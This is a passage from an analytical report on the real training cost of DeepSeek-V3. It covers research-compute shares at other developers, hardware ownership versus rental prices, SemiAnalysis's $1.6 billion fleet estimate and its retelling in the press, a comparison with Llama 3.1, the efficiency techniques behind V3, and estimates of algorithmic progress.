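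GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the estimated cost of OpenAI's final runs. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 an hour per GPU. These ranges give a cost of $130 million to $1.2 billion, with a middle estimate of about $390 million, out of roughly $480 million for all the final runs. Even if GPT-4.5 cost $1.2 billion, final runs would make up only about a quarter of the $5 billion, so the finding that most of the money went elsewhere is more reliable than the 9.6% estimate of their share.

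MiniMax's result also depends heavily on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02. Its final run may have cost from $5 million to $51 million, and the middle estimate of $18 million is about 40% of the company's training compute for released models. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls from 22.6% to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. But 12.2% is too low, because it leaves out Hailuo's final runs but still counts Hailuo's experiments in the total. Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue. If Hailuo also used a third of the research compute, the share for the other models would be about 18%.

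For Z.ai, the bias probably goes the other way. Its $216 million covers only computing bought from other companies, and it also has some equipment of its own. If Z.ai used any of that equipment for research, the total was higher than $216 million and the share spent on final runs was lower than 12.3%.

All three shares measure money, and would be different if they measured arithmetic. Chips sit idle more often during research, when jobs fail or engineers are looking for a fault. If OpenAI's other research had half the utilisation of its final runs, those runs would account for about 17% of the arithmetic, compared with 9.6% of the money. Morrison mistakenly cites this difference in utilisation as a reason why the gap would be wider in arithmetic than in dollars.

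The Allen Institute's records are more precise because they count actual GPU-hours. For Olmo 3, final runs took 17.8% of the total, between the shares for Z.ai and MiniMax. For the institute's earlier models, Morrison and colleagues report that development took 680,000 of 1.65 million GPU-hours, so final runs took about 59%. The later paper describes development as about half of the earlier project's total compute, but the original states that development's environmental impact was about half that of training, or a third of the two combined.

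Morrison attributes the growth in development work mainly to additional training stages, each needing its own experiments. That can explain only part of the growth, because development took 68.5% of the GPU-hours for Olmo 3's pre-training alone. The final run can also take a large share of a small project's compute. SmolLM3's main run took 63% of its pre-training compute.

OpenAI's split may have changed as well. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. That sum includes the cost of serving users, but it means the 2024 figures describe a much smaller company.

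### What the shares would imply for V3

Dividing $5.576 million by one of these shares gives what V3's research compute would have cost if DeepSeek had split its spending the same way.

| Developer or model | Share of final runs | Research compute for V3 at that share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 9.6% of spending | $58 million |
| Z.ai, 2024–25 | 12.3% of spending | $45 million |
| Olmo 3 | 17.8% of GPU-hours | $31 million |
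| MiniMax, 2024–25 | 22.6% of spending | $25 million |
| Earlier Allen Institute models | 59% of GPU-hours | $9 million |
| SmolLM3, pre-training only | 63% of GPU-hours | $9 million |

The three companies give a range of about $25 million to $58 million. These totals include the final run, so the omitted computation would cost $19 million to $53 million. Salaries and data purchases would be extra.

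These numbers illustrate how large the omission could be, but they are not an estimate for DeepSeek. Nobody outside the company knows its share, and the shares in the table differ by a factor of more than six. Those for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai cover everything each company released in a year. DeepSeek released other models in 2024, so V3 would account for only part of its research compute. DeepSeek may also have avoided some experiments by learning from other companies' published work.

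The division is also likely to give too low a result for a developer that put unusual effort into efficient training. DeepSeek's engineers worked hard to make the final run cheap, and that work required experiments. If they had skipped it and the run had cost twice as much, the division would give twice as much research compute, even though DeepSeek would have done less research. It is impossible to tell how far this applies to V3 without DeepSeek's accounts.

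### Which model should pay for shared research?

One could reply that research shared by several models should not count as a cost of any single one. DeepSeek had already paid to develop V2's attention mechanism when it designed V3, so reusing it cost nothing extra, and cancelling V3 would not have recovered the money. This reasoning is correct for a company deciding whether to train its next model, because only the additional costs matter to that decision.

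This reply justifies only some of what DeepSeek left out. The company ran the three sets of ablations to settle V3's design, and its annotators checked answers for V3's training data. Later models may have benefited from this work too, but DeepSeek did it for V3. If the same reasoning were applied to every model, around 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 would count toward no model's cost, even though the company could not have built its models without most of it.

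Dividing the shared costs is fairer, but there is no single correct way to do it. Olmo 3 comes in 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter sizes, and Morrison reports one total for the development of both. At $2 per GPU-hour, the final runs of the 7-billion-parameter models cost $0.5 million. Adding a share of development brings the cost of the smaller size to $2.9 million if development costs are divided in proportion to each size's final runs, or $7.4 million if they are divided equally. An equal split is defensible because the team worked out much of the recipe on small models.

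The $25 million to $58 million range for V3 depends on the proportional rule, which assigns research costs to each model according to the cost of its final run.

The costs of V3 and R1 are especially hard to separate because each model contributed to the other's development. Each model's cost should therefore include part of the other's, but including all of it would count the same work twice.

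## Owned hardware and the $1.6 billion counter-estimate

The $5.576 million figure is based on rental prices, but DeepSeek trained V3 on chips it already had. Some critics concluded that the figure leaves out the hardware altogether. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), a report by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, put the cost of DeepSeek's servers at about $1.6 billion, and several news outlets compared this amount with the $5.576 million as if both described one model. Working out what the final run would have cost an owner of the hardware helps show how the two numbers relate.

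### What an hour costs an owner

A company that rents out AI chips has to recover the price of its servers before newer ones make them uncompetitive. Its rental fees also have to cover networking, data-centre space, electricity, repairs, loan interest and the hours when nobody rents the chips, and they should leave a profit. A developer that trains on its own chips has most of the same expenses, but doesn't pay for a rental company's profit.

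The largest expense is the server. Laurent (2026), in *Data Center GPU Prices*, gives a price of $250,000 to $320,000 for a server with eight H100s in August 2026. This is only a stand-in, since DeepSeek used H800s, bought them earlier and has not disclosed what it paid. Spreading the price evenly over four years gives:

hourly server cost per chip = server price ÷ 8 ÷ (4 × 8,760)

The result is between $0.89 and $1.14. The network between servers adds about 23%, if its cost relative to the servers matches the average that Cottier and colleagues found.

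The online calculator *GPU TCO Analysis* assumes that an eight-chip server draws at most 10.2 kilowatts and that electricity costs 6 to 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. According to SemiAnalysis, cooling and power losses add about 25% to electricity use in the newest facilities of specialised GPU cloud companies and 40% or more in most shared data centres. The table applies these numbers to V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours.

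| Expense | Cost per GPU-hour | Cost for V3's final run |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, over four years | $0.89–1.14 | $2.5–3.2 million |
| Network | $0.21–0.27 | $0.6–0.7 million |
| Electricity and cooling | $0.10–0.21 | $0.3–0.6 million |
| Total | $1.20–1.62 | $3.3–4.5 million |

The total is 60 to 81% of $5.576 million. It leaves out data-centre space and repairs. CloudRift's *The True Cost of GPU Ownership* gives typical rates of about $185 a month per kilowatt of peak power for space, and 4% of the server's price each year for spare parts. Together these could add up to $1.3 million, though CloudRift notes that large customers pay less.

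The result also depends on how quickly the chips lose value. Spreading the purchase price evenly over four years assigns 25% of it to the first year, while the method of Cottier and colleagues assigns 32%. At 32%, the total in the table rises to between $4.2 million and $5.6 million.

SemiAnalysis calculated that even a cloud company that runs its data centre rather badly and borrows at 13% interest would pay only $1.525 per GPU-hour for H100s, everything included. At that rate, V3's final run would cost $4.3 million, about three quarters of what DeepSeek reported.

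All these estimates are close to $5.576 million, and most are below it. A rent of $2 an hour therefore covers the wear on the servers during the run. Adding the purchase price of the 2,048 chips to the $5.576 million counts part of the hardware twice.

### What the rent leaves out

V3's cluster of 2,048 chips needs 256 servers, which would cost $64 million to $82 million at Laurent's prices, not including the network. A 57-day run uses about 4% of the servers' four-year life. A developer who rents can return the chips after the run, but an owner has to raise the whole sum before training starts and then find other uses for the chips for the remaining 96%.

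Idle time raises an owner's cost per useful hour. If a chip costs $1.525 an hour whether or not anyone uses it, and does useful work three quarters of the time, each useful hour costs about $2. If it does useful work only half the time, each useful hour costs $3.05, and V3's final run would come to $8.5 million. DeepSeek has not said how busy its chips are.

The $5.576 million rent for one run also excludes the company's other chips, which it uses for work such as experiments and serving users. Those chips account for most of the gap between that figure and SemiAnalysis's $1.6 billion estimate.

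### The fleet that SemiAnalysis described

In a SemiAnalysis report published on 31 January 2025, Patel and colleagues said they believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, which include the H100, H800 and H20. They put the totals at around 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and mentioned orders for many more H20s. They were confident that DeepSeek had invested more than $500 million in GPUs. They estimated capital expenditure on all its servers at about $1.6 billion, and the cost of operating the clusters at another $944 million.

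*DeepSeek*, an article on the German technology site heise, gives a fuller breakdown of the same estimate. It lists 30,000 H20s and 10,000 of the older A100s, which brings the total to 60,000 chips. According to heise, the $1.6 billion pays for the servers for all 60,000. Operating costs are additional, and the estimate excludes the development teams' salaries.

The $500 million figure is compatible with the $1.6 billion one because it is a minimum for GPUs alone, while the $1.6 billion is a best estimate for complete servers. In the training runs that Cottier and colleagues analysed, AI chips made up about 60% of the cost of a server. At that share, chips would account for a little under $1 billion of the $1.6 billion.

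The public part of the report gives readers little to check these numbers with. Patel and colleagues say what they "believe" and refer readers to their Accelerator Model, a product for paying clients, for the detailed analysis. They do not publish purchase records or name a supplier. They mention job advertisements in which DeepSeek offered unlimited use of tens of thousands of GPUs, which supports the general scale but not the exact number or the mix of chips. DeepSeek has described the 2,048 H800s it used for V3, and several accounts mention High-Flyer's purchase of 10,000 A100s in 2021. Readers have to trust SemiAnalysis for the remaining 48,000 or so of the 60,000 chips.

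The paper on R1 leaves out how much computation the model took. Patel and colleagues call this omission deliberate and argue that the number would have revealed a larger fleet. That may be the motive, but a company can have other reasons to keep such a number private, so the omission is weak evidence.

High-Flyer and DeepSeek shared the chips and used them for trading as well as for serving users, training and research. Patel and colleagues do not divide the cost among these uses in the public text. So even if the $1.6 billion figure is accurate, it is an upper limit on what DeepSeek had invested in servers for AI development, and the real amount could be much lower.

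### Testing the two figures against each other

The estimate implies a price per GPU-hour, which can be compared with DeepSeek's $2. If the $1.6 billion and the $944 million together pay for 60,000 GPUs over four years, the total is $2.54 billion for 2.1 billion GPU-hours, or $1.21 per GPU-hour. V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours would then cost $3.4 million, or $4 million if the total paid for 50,000 GPUs instead.

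An H800 probably cost more than the average chip in this fleet, which includes many A100s and H20s, so V3's share of the hardware cost would be somewhat higher, but still a few million dollars. SemiAnalysis's server estimate and the $5.576 million figure could both be correct, because the final run used only about one in 750 of the GPU-hours the fleet could provide over four years.

This calculation assumes that the $944 million covers four years, which the public text does not specify. If it were an annual cost, operating each of the 60,000 chips would cost about $1.80 an hour, more than the $1.525 that SemiAnalysis gives for an H100 with the purchase price and interest included. Spread over four years, the operating cost is 45 cents an hour, almost exactly what CloudRift's rates for space and spare parts imply for an H100 server. The $944 million must therefore cover several years, and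 four is a good guess.

Patel and colleagues say the $5.576 million excludes the cost of owning the hardware. For the final run this is wrong, as their own firm's $1.525 figure shows. They are right that the $5.576 million excludes research and development, and they aptly compare it to one part on a product's bill of materials.

On the same assumptions, the whole fleet costs about $636 million a year. The illustrative range for V3's research compute, $25 million to $58 million, is less than a tenth of that. Work on other models, serving users and High-Flyer's trading could account for much of the difference. DeepSeek may also have received some of its H20s too late to use them for V3, or SemiAnalysis may have overestimated the fleet. Only DeepSeek's accounts could show which explanation matters most.

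### How others retold the estimate

In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. heise suggests that Wang may have counted all of DeepSeek's Hopper GPUs as H100s, a mistake Patel and colleagues explicitly warned against. The difference is large, because in heise's breakdown 30,000 of the 50,000 are the much slower H20s.

Many retellings presented the cost of the fleet as the cost of a model. Deccan Herald, an Indian newspaper, said DeepSeek had cost $1.3 billion to train, rather than $6 million. The article correctly calls the amount server capital expenditure, but then says much of it goes to operating and maintaining the clusters, which capital expenditure does not cover. This error is easy to make because the SemiAnalysis report gives the $1.6 billion "with" an operating cost of $944 million.

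Deccan Herald wrote $1.3 billion, but the report now gives $1.6 billion, and the reason for the difference is unclear. The newspaper otherwise follows the report closely, including its warning about H100s. SemiAnalysis may have raised its estimate soon after publication, though the public text doesn't mention a revision, or the newspaper may have made a mistake.

The technology site TechSpot contrasted the $5.576 million with "true costs" of $1.6 billion. It also attributed the smaller figure to R1, though DeepSeek had reported it for V3. Later, the article correctly described the $1.6 billion as the company's investment in servers and explained that High-Flyer shares the chips. A reader who stopped after the first paragraph would have thought that DeepSeek had understated the cost of one model by a factor of almost 300.

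Tom's Hardware argued, more carefully, that the size of the fleet undermines the idea that DeepSeek had reinvented AI with "dramatically lower investments" than the industry's leaders. This is a reasonable point about the company, because a developer with $1.6 billion of servers is not small. It does not affect DeepSeek's efficiency claim, which concerns how many GPU-hours the final run took, because a company with a large fleet can still train a particular model cheaply.

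A fair comparison would set DeepSeek's chip fleet against its competitors' fleets. Amodei made this comparison in a passage quoted on the website AI for Less Suffering. He guessed that 50,000 Hopper chips would be within a factor of two or three of what the major American AI companies had, and that the chips had cost around $1 billion. He added that "we can't be certain it is true" that DeepSeek had that many.

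### Who made the estimates, and what they sell

Amodei cites SemiAnalysis for the number of chips, as do heise, TechSpot, Tom's Hardware and Deccan Herald, so the 50,000 chips and the $1.6 billion come from a single source. Amodei's $1 billion is his own guess, based on the same chip count.

SemiAnalysis does business with the companies that buy, rent and sell AI chips. It maintains rental price indices for clients, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) mentions that the firm spends a good amount of time helping AI developers find chips to rent. This work gives it better information than most outsiders have about who owns which chips. It also gives the firm a commercial interest in strong demand for chips, and the idea that a leading model needs only $6 million of computing threatened that demand.

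The firm also does commissioned research. Nebius, which rents out GPUs, paid SemiAnalysis to compare providers for *Calculating the Total Cost of a GPU Cluster*, and SemiAnalysis found Nebius cheapest for all three workloads it modelled. Amazon's cloud service was 9% more expensive than Nebius when both charged the same hourly price, but up to 113% more expensive at the market prices SemiAnalysis had collected. The result suits the client, but it also illustrates how much the hourly price of a GPU varies between providers.

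Wang's company supplied training data to AI developers, including American competitors of DeepSeek. Amodei runs one of those competitors and wanted stricter limits on chip sales to China. If DeepSeek had a large hidden fleet, its success would be easier to explain without conceding that it was much more efficient. These interests are a reason to prefer evidence that others can check, though they don't prove that anyone gave a false number. No such evidence is public for most of the fleet.

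### DeepSeek's funding and data-centre plans in 2026

SemiAnalysis described DeepSeek as it was in early 2025, when High-Flyer paid for everything. The company has since grown far larger. Li (2026) reported in *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* on 17 June 2026 that DeepSeek had closed its first round of outside funding. It raised more than 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion, at a valuation above $50 billion. Some accounts date the round to May and give the amount as $7 billion.

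A second round followed in October. Gonzalez (2026), in *China’s AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B*, reported that the company had raised around $15 billion after increasing its target twice. On the same day, Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) gave the same size but still described the round as a plan that investors might complete within days. The Chinese state-run newspaper relied on a report in Shanghai Securities News, and DeepSeek did not comment.

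The money is meant for model training, computing infrastructure and recruitment, with computing power as the main priority. Global Times also cites an industry analyst who believes DeepSeek is already training models with more than 2 trillion parameters, about three times as many as V3. The analyst expects most leading Chinese models to reach 5 to 8 trillion in 2027.

According to Gonzalez, analysts think the October round prepares DeepSeek to list its shares soon. A listing could do more to settle the argument about its costs than any outside estimate, because accounts like those of MiniMax and Z.ai might show how much DeepSeek spent on research compute in the year it developed V3.

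DeepSeek also plans to buy chips from the Chinese company Huawei. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report in which unnamed people familiar with the matter said that DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips in a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia. The chips would fill only part of the site, which is eventually supposed to draw about a gigawatt of power. If V3's servers used as much power as H100 servers, its cluster would draw less than 4 megawatts, including cooling, so the finished site would draw nearly 300 times as much.

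Сизов (2026) reports in *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei*, a Ukrainian version of the Bloomberg report, that a shortage of parts such as advanced memory limits Huawei to a few hundred thousand of these chips in 2026. Other customers want them too, so delivering DeepSeek's order could take more than a year. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, part of the site is expected to start running in late 2027 or early 2028. It also states that nobody has disclosed the size of the order, which the other two articles contradict. All three depend on Bloomberg's sources, and DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan.

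The 160,000 chips would be about three times the number of Hoppers in SemiAnalysis's estimate, but the ratio doesn't measure computing power, because a Huawei chip and an Nvidia chip do different amounts of work. DeepSeek has no current plans to train models on the Huawei chips. Huawei designed the 950DT for training as well, and DeepSeek has tried to train earlier models on Huawei chips, but it still relies on Nvidia for training. DeepSeek would use the planned cluster to answer users' requests, so the cost would be part of running a service.

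## How much cheaper DeepSeek-V3 was than comparable models

V3's $5.576 million looked very low compared with both the more than $100 million that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4 had cost and the billions of dollars that American AI companies spend every year.

Altman's figure for GPT-4 makes V3 about 18 times cheaper, but GPT-4 came out 21 months earlier, and Altman did not explain what his figure included. A closer match is the amortised cost of $40 million that Cottier and colleagues estimated for GPT-4's final run. By the same method, V3's run would have cost roughly $4.2 million to $5.6 million, or seven to ten times less. By a common estimate, the cost of a given level of ability falls three- to fourfold a year, which is 7- to 11-fold over 21 months, so a gap of this size is normal. V3 was also more capable than GPT-4, so it was probably somewhat ahead of this trend.

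The second comparison is between the cost of one training run and the budgets of whole companies, which also cover research and other models. Amodei rejected it, denying that DeepSeek did for $6 million "what cost US AI companies billions".

### Llama 3.1 405B

The best comparison is with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, five months before V3. Meta and DeepSeek both published their GPU-hours, and both trained on about 15 trillion tokens using chips with the same peak speed. Training the 405-billion-parameter model took 30.84 million GPU-hours, according to Meta's figures in Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*. Lockwood's *Llama 3.1* puts the token count at 15.6 trillion.

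| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 405 billion | 10.9 |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion | 1.05 |
| Arithmetic, by the rule of six | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 11.5 |
| GPU-hours | 2.788 million | 30.84 million | 11.1 |
| Cost at $2 an hour | $5.6 million | $61.7 million | 11.1 |

When DeepSeek published its report, Willison noted in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf* that Llama had taken 11 times as many GPU-hours to train as DeepSeek-V3, and added that Llama is the smaller model. That comparison makes the gap look puzzling because it uses total parameters. The amount of arithmetic in training depends on active parameters, of which Llama has 11 times as many.

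The two models' GPU-hours differ by almost the same ratio as their arithmetic, so the chips must have worked at almost the same speed. Meta's chips each averaged about 341 trillion operations a second over all the hours it reported, and DeepSeek's averaged 343 trillion in pre-training. Meta's total may include interruptions and later stages, since it reported about 400 trillion operations a second for the main phase. Either way, V3 was cheaper because each token needed about an eleventh of the arithmetic, not because DeepSeek got noticeably more arithmetic out of each GPU-hour.

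DeepSeek's work on speed still mattered, because without it the sparse design and the slower connections would have left its chips well behind Meta's.

The factor of 11 also depends on which model V3 is compared with. Lockwood notes that Meta deliberately avoided a mixture of experts, so Llama 3.1 405B needed a lot of computing to reach its level of ability. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 took only 7 million GPU-hours, 2.5 times as many as V3, but it was a much weaker model. Epoch AI points out that the closely related Llama 3 70B used about twice as much arithmetic as V3 and still did significantly worse on benchmarks. It attributes this to V3's newer design, and possibly to better data. V3 was therefore a real advance on Meta's models at both sizes, but "11 times cheaper" describes its advantage over one design that needed an unusual amount of computing.

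### What made V3 cheap to train

The largest saving came from the sparse experts. Each layer of a language model has an attention step and a second step that processes each token separately and normally contains most of the parameters. In V3, the second step consists of the experts. A routing step scores each expert by comparing the numbers that represent the token with a set of numbers for that expert. The eight highest-scoring experts process the token, and the layer adds up their results, giving more weight to experts with higher scores.

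Each token uses nine of 257 experts, including the shared expert, or 3.5%. It uses 5.5% of all parameters, because every token also goes through the attention step. Pre-training a dense version of V3, which would use all 671 billion parameters for each token, would have taken 18 times as much arithmetic and cost about $97 million. That comparison exaggerates the saving, because a dense model of that size would probably have been better than V3. A fair comparison would be with a dense model of equal ability, but DeepSeek did not train one.

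To spread work across all the experts, DeepSeek adds an adjustable bonus to each one's score. After every training step, the training program lowers the bonus for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. The bonus affects which experts a token goes to but not how much weight their results receive, so it doesn't distort the model's calculations very much.

The experts also create traffic between chips. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, this communication would take about as long as the computation, so doing one after the other would roughly double the training time. DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method called DualPipe to do both at once. It pairs part of the prediction work for one batch of text with part of the adjustment work for another, so a chip can calculate for the first batch while sending and receiving data for the second.

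DualPipe also reduces the time chips spend waiting for their first batch. DeepSeek divided the model's layers among 16 groups of chips, and each batch passes from group to group, so the later groups are idle until the first batch reaches them. DualPipe feeds batches in from both ends of the chain, which gives the later groups work sooner. This takes more memory, because the chips have to hold two copies of the parameters.

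The third saving came from 8-bit arithmetic, which can double the speed of the large multiplications that make up most of the work. But an 8-bit number can take at most 256 different values, so the training software has to scale each group of numbers to fit the available range. One extreme value can force it to round all the others in the group very coarsely. DeepSeek limited this loss of precision by using small groups of 128 numbers for the data passing through the model and blocks of 128 by 128 for the parameters.

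The chips added another source of error, because an H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up the products of 8-bit numbers. In one of DeepSeek's tests, this produced errors of nearly 2%. DeepSeek's software therefore moves the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. With these measures, the training error in test models stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit arithmetic.

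DeepSeek does not report how much time the 8-bit arithmetic and the overlapping each saved in the final run. Each could at most have halved the time, but their effects do not simply multiply, because overlapping saves time only while the chips have calculations to do during data transfers. If the calculations become twice as fast and the traffic stays the same, the chips have to wait for data. Sending some of the data in 8-bit form helped keep communication in balance with calculation.

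### Methods that mainly make V3 cheaper to run

DeepSeek states that V3 uses compressed attention for efficient inference (generating replies) and experts for economical training. Compressed attention shrinks the store of values that the model keeps for earlier tokens while it writes. Training doesn't need this store because the whole text is available from the start, so the model can process all its tokens together. DeepSeek's training software also calculates some of the values in the attention step twice to save memory, which adds a little arithmetic.

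People still credit compressed attention with the low training cost. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) lists it first among the improvements that let DeepSeek train V3 in so few GPU-hours. But the same article puts the training gain from multi-query attention, an earlier memory-saving method, at 1x, which means no gain.

Compressed attention may have indirectly reduced the training V3 needed, because a method that improves a model's quality lets it reach a given level with less training. In DeepSeek's tests for V2, models with compressed attention did better than models with other memory-saving methods. Epoch AI thinks compressed attention might have contributed to V3's quality but is unsure how far to trust the tests.

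DeepSeek trained the model to predict two tokens ahead so that it would learn more from each token, though this requires some extra arithmetic in training. Afterwards, DeepSeek can discard the part of the model added for this or use it to speed up replies by drafting tokens in advance.

### Whether V3 was on trend

Amodei argued in January 2025 that V3's cost should not have surprised anyone. His starting point is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic had trained 9 to 12 months earlier for "a few $10M's". He guesses that improvements in methods and hardware reduce the cost of a given level of ability about fourfold a year. By the time DeepSeek trained V3, a model as good as Sonnet should therefore have cost a third to a quarter as much. He also judges V3 to be the weaker model, by an amount equivalent to halving the training budget. This gives:

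expected saving ≈ 4 (a year of progress) × 2 (lower ability) = 8

If Sonnet cost $30 million, for example, the expected cost of V3 would be $3.8 million. DeepSeek reported more than that, which is why Amodei calls V3 "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

The calculation depends on the age gap between the models. Amodei describes V3 as close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older, but his factor of four assumes a full year. At fourfold a year, costs fall only 2.2- to 3.2-fold in 7 to 10 months. Together with the factor of two for ability, the expected reduction is 4.5- to 6.3-fold. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 should have cost $4.7 million to $6.7 million. The reported $5.576 million is near the middle of that range, so on Amodei's own assumptions V3 was on trend rather than behind it.

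Sonnet's cost is also uncertain because Amodei declined to give an exact number. V3 was 3.6 times cheaper if Sonnet cost $20 million, and nine times cheaper if it cost $50 million. It is also unclear whether Anthropic calculated its cost from rental prices, as DeepSeek did.

The models' relative ability affects the expected cost even more. On DeepSeek's benchmarks, V3 was comparable to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o. It did particularly well in mathematics and slightly worse than Sonnet in software engineering. Amodei counters that Sonnet remained much better at real-world coding. If the two models were equally good, the factor of two for the difference in ability no longer applies, and the expected cost rises to between $9.4 million and $13.4 million. V3 would then have cost about half of what the trend predicted.

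As a competitor, Amodei had a reason to play down V3, and only his company knows what Sonnet cost. But Epoch AI, which does not sell models, came to a similar view, estimating that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American companies in efficiency. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* describes V3 as "just one example" of a long trend in which the computation needed for a given level of performance falls by about a factor of three each year.

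One reply collected in *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* complains that Amodei's essay ignores R1-Zero, a model DeepSeek trained to reason by reinforcement learning, which the reader considered the company's most important result. This is a fair criticism of Amodei's low opinion of R1 as an innovation, but it is irrelevant to what V3 cost.

The comparison with Llama is harder to reconcile with a fourfold annual decline, which would account for only a 1.8-fold reduction over the five months between the two models. V3 took an eleventh of Llama's GPU-hours. At that pace, the improvement over a full year would be more than 300-fold, which is absurd as a general rate. The likely explanation is that Llama was already behind the best available methods when Meta released it. Sparse designs were not new, and DeepSeek had already used one for V2.

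A saving that is "on trend" can still be hard to achieve. Cost trends come from the combined inventions of many developers, and Amodei praises DeepSeek's engineering as genuine innovation. He argues that other companies were making similar gains, so V3 did not give DeepSeek a cost advantage they could not match.

### Newer estimates of the trend

Amodei's fourfold rate was a guess, and researchers have since published many estimates. They disagree widely, partly because they measure different things.

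The most common estimate of efficiency gains in language models is about threefold a year. It comes from a 2024 study of 231 models, which found that the computation needed for a given level of pre-training performance halved every 8.4 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also relies on a 2024 study and gives a range of two- to sixfold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold, based on what users pay to reach a given benchmark score. It includes only open models, to reduce the effect of competition, and adjusts for falling hardware prices.

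*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the similar estimates from training and from prices as agreement. This somewhat supports a threefold yearly rate, but a method can make a model cheaper to run without making it cheaper to train, as V3's compressed attention shows. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* sets both estimates beside Amodei's informed guess of fourfold a year. All three figures imply that costs halve every six to eight months, though the first two measure different things.

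Studies based on benchmark performance give higher estimates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models of similar ability and finds that the computation needed to train them fell by a median of about tenfold a year. Results ranged from twofold to 400-fold, and the paper calls the method "quite unreliable". In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the researcher Anson Ho reviews the evidence and also estimates about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to 50-fold.

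Such comparisons can produce enormous annual rates of improvement when the models were released close together. Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI released a month after xAI's Grok 4. GPT-5 performed about as well with about a fifth of the training computation. Over a year, that rate would amount to a 5¹²-fold improvement, or more than 200 million-fold. The comparison between V3 and Llama has the same problem to a lesser degree.

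DeepSeek was trying to reach a level of ability that others had already reached, so the most relevant rate may be the one for followers. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates this rate from the cheapest models to reach each level. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Its weighted average is 60-fold a year, but its median is 16-fold, and its overall guess is 20-fold, with a range of 2 to 200. A reply to the version on the forum LessWrong calls 60-fold too high but also considers threefold too low for followers. Followers can save money in ways that leaders can't, for example by training on a leading model's outputs.

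Better algorithms account for only part of these rates. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach finds an improvement of only about 1.6-fold a year when the data and model size stay the same. Ho suspects that most of the rest comes from better training data. He notes that DeepSeek released V3 almost six years after OpenAI released GPT-2, so a tenfold improvement each year would make V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2. The two models' designs differ too little to explain that.

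The gain from better algorithms also depends on the size of the computing budget. Gundlach and colleagues trained models of different sizes and designs for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). In very small models, all the improvements they tested gave a combined gain of about eightfold, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study implies for a decade. When they extrapolated to large models, 72% of the improvement (on a logarithmic scale) came from replacing an older design with the transformer, which V3 and nearly all current language models use. The largest gains therefore came from a few changes that help most at large scale. Because the experiments were small, the result for large models depends on extrapolating by a factor of about 100,000.

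The table shows what these rates would imply for V3 if Sonnet cost $30 million and DeepSeek trained V3 nine months later. The third column is based on Amodei's judgement that V3 was weaker, and the last column is based on the assumption that the models were equally good.

| Fall in cost per year | Basis | Expected cost if V3 was weaker | Expected cost if V3 was equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach, same data and model size | $10.5 million | $21.1 million |
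| 3-fold | 2024 study; *The Price of Progress* | $6.6 million | $13.2 million |
| 4-fold | Amodei | $5.3 million | $10.6 million |
| 10-fold | Ho, best guess | $2.7 million | $5.3 million |
| 20-fold | MIRI, followers | $1.6 million | $3.2 million |

DeepSeek's $5.576 million fits a fourfold rate if V3 was the weaker model, and a tenfold rate if the two models were equal. If they were equal and the rate was threefold, V3 cost less than half the expected amount. With Ho's full range of 2 to 50, any cost from $0.8 million to $18 million would be on trend. Amodei's conclusion is therefore plausible but hard to disprove, because the trend is so uncertain that almost any cost DeepSeek might have reported would fit it. The evidence is stronger against the opposite claim, that V3 broke with everything before it, which would require a much lower cost or a much slower trend than most of these estimates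 suggest.

### The 2026 estimate of one tenth

In 2026 Xiong Wei, an analyst at the Swiss bank UBS, estimated that leading Chinese models cost about a tenth as much to train as their top foreign competitors (Zhang 2026, *Chinese AI's Cost Advantage Keeps Growing, UBS Securities Says*). She attributed part of the gap to the smaller size of Chinese models and a larger part to better algorithms and engineering. She also said that Chinese developers focus more on cost because they have less computing power, and that they learn from one another's published research.

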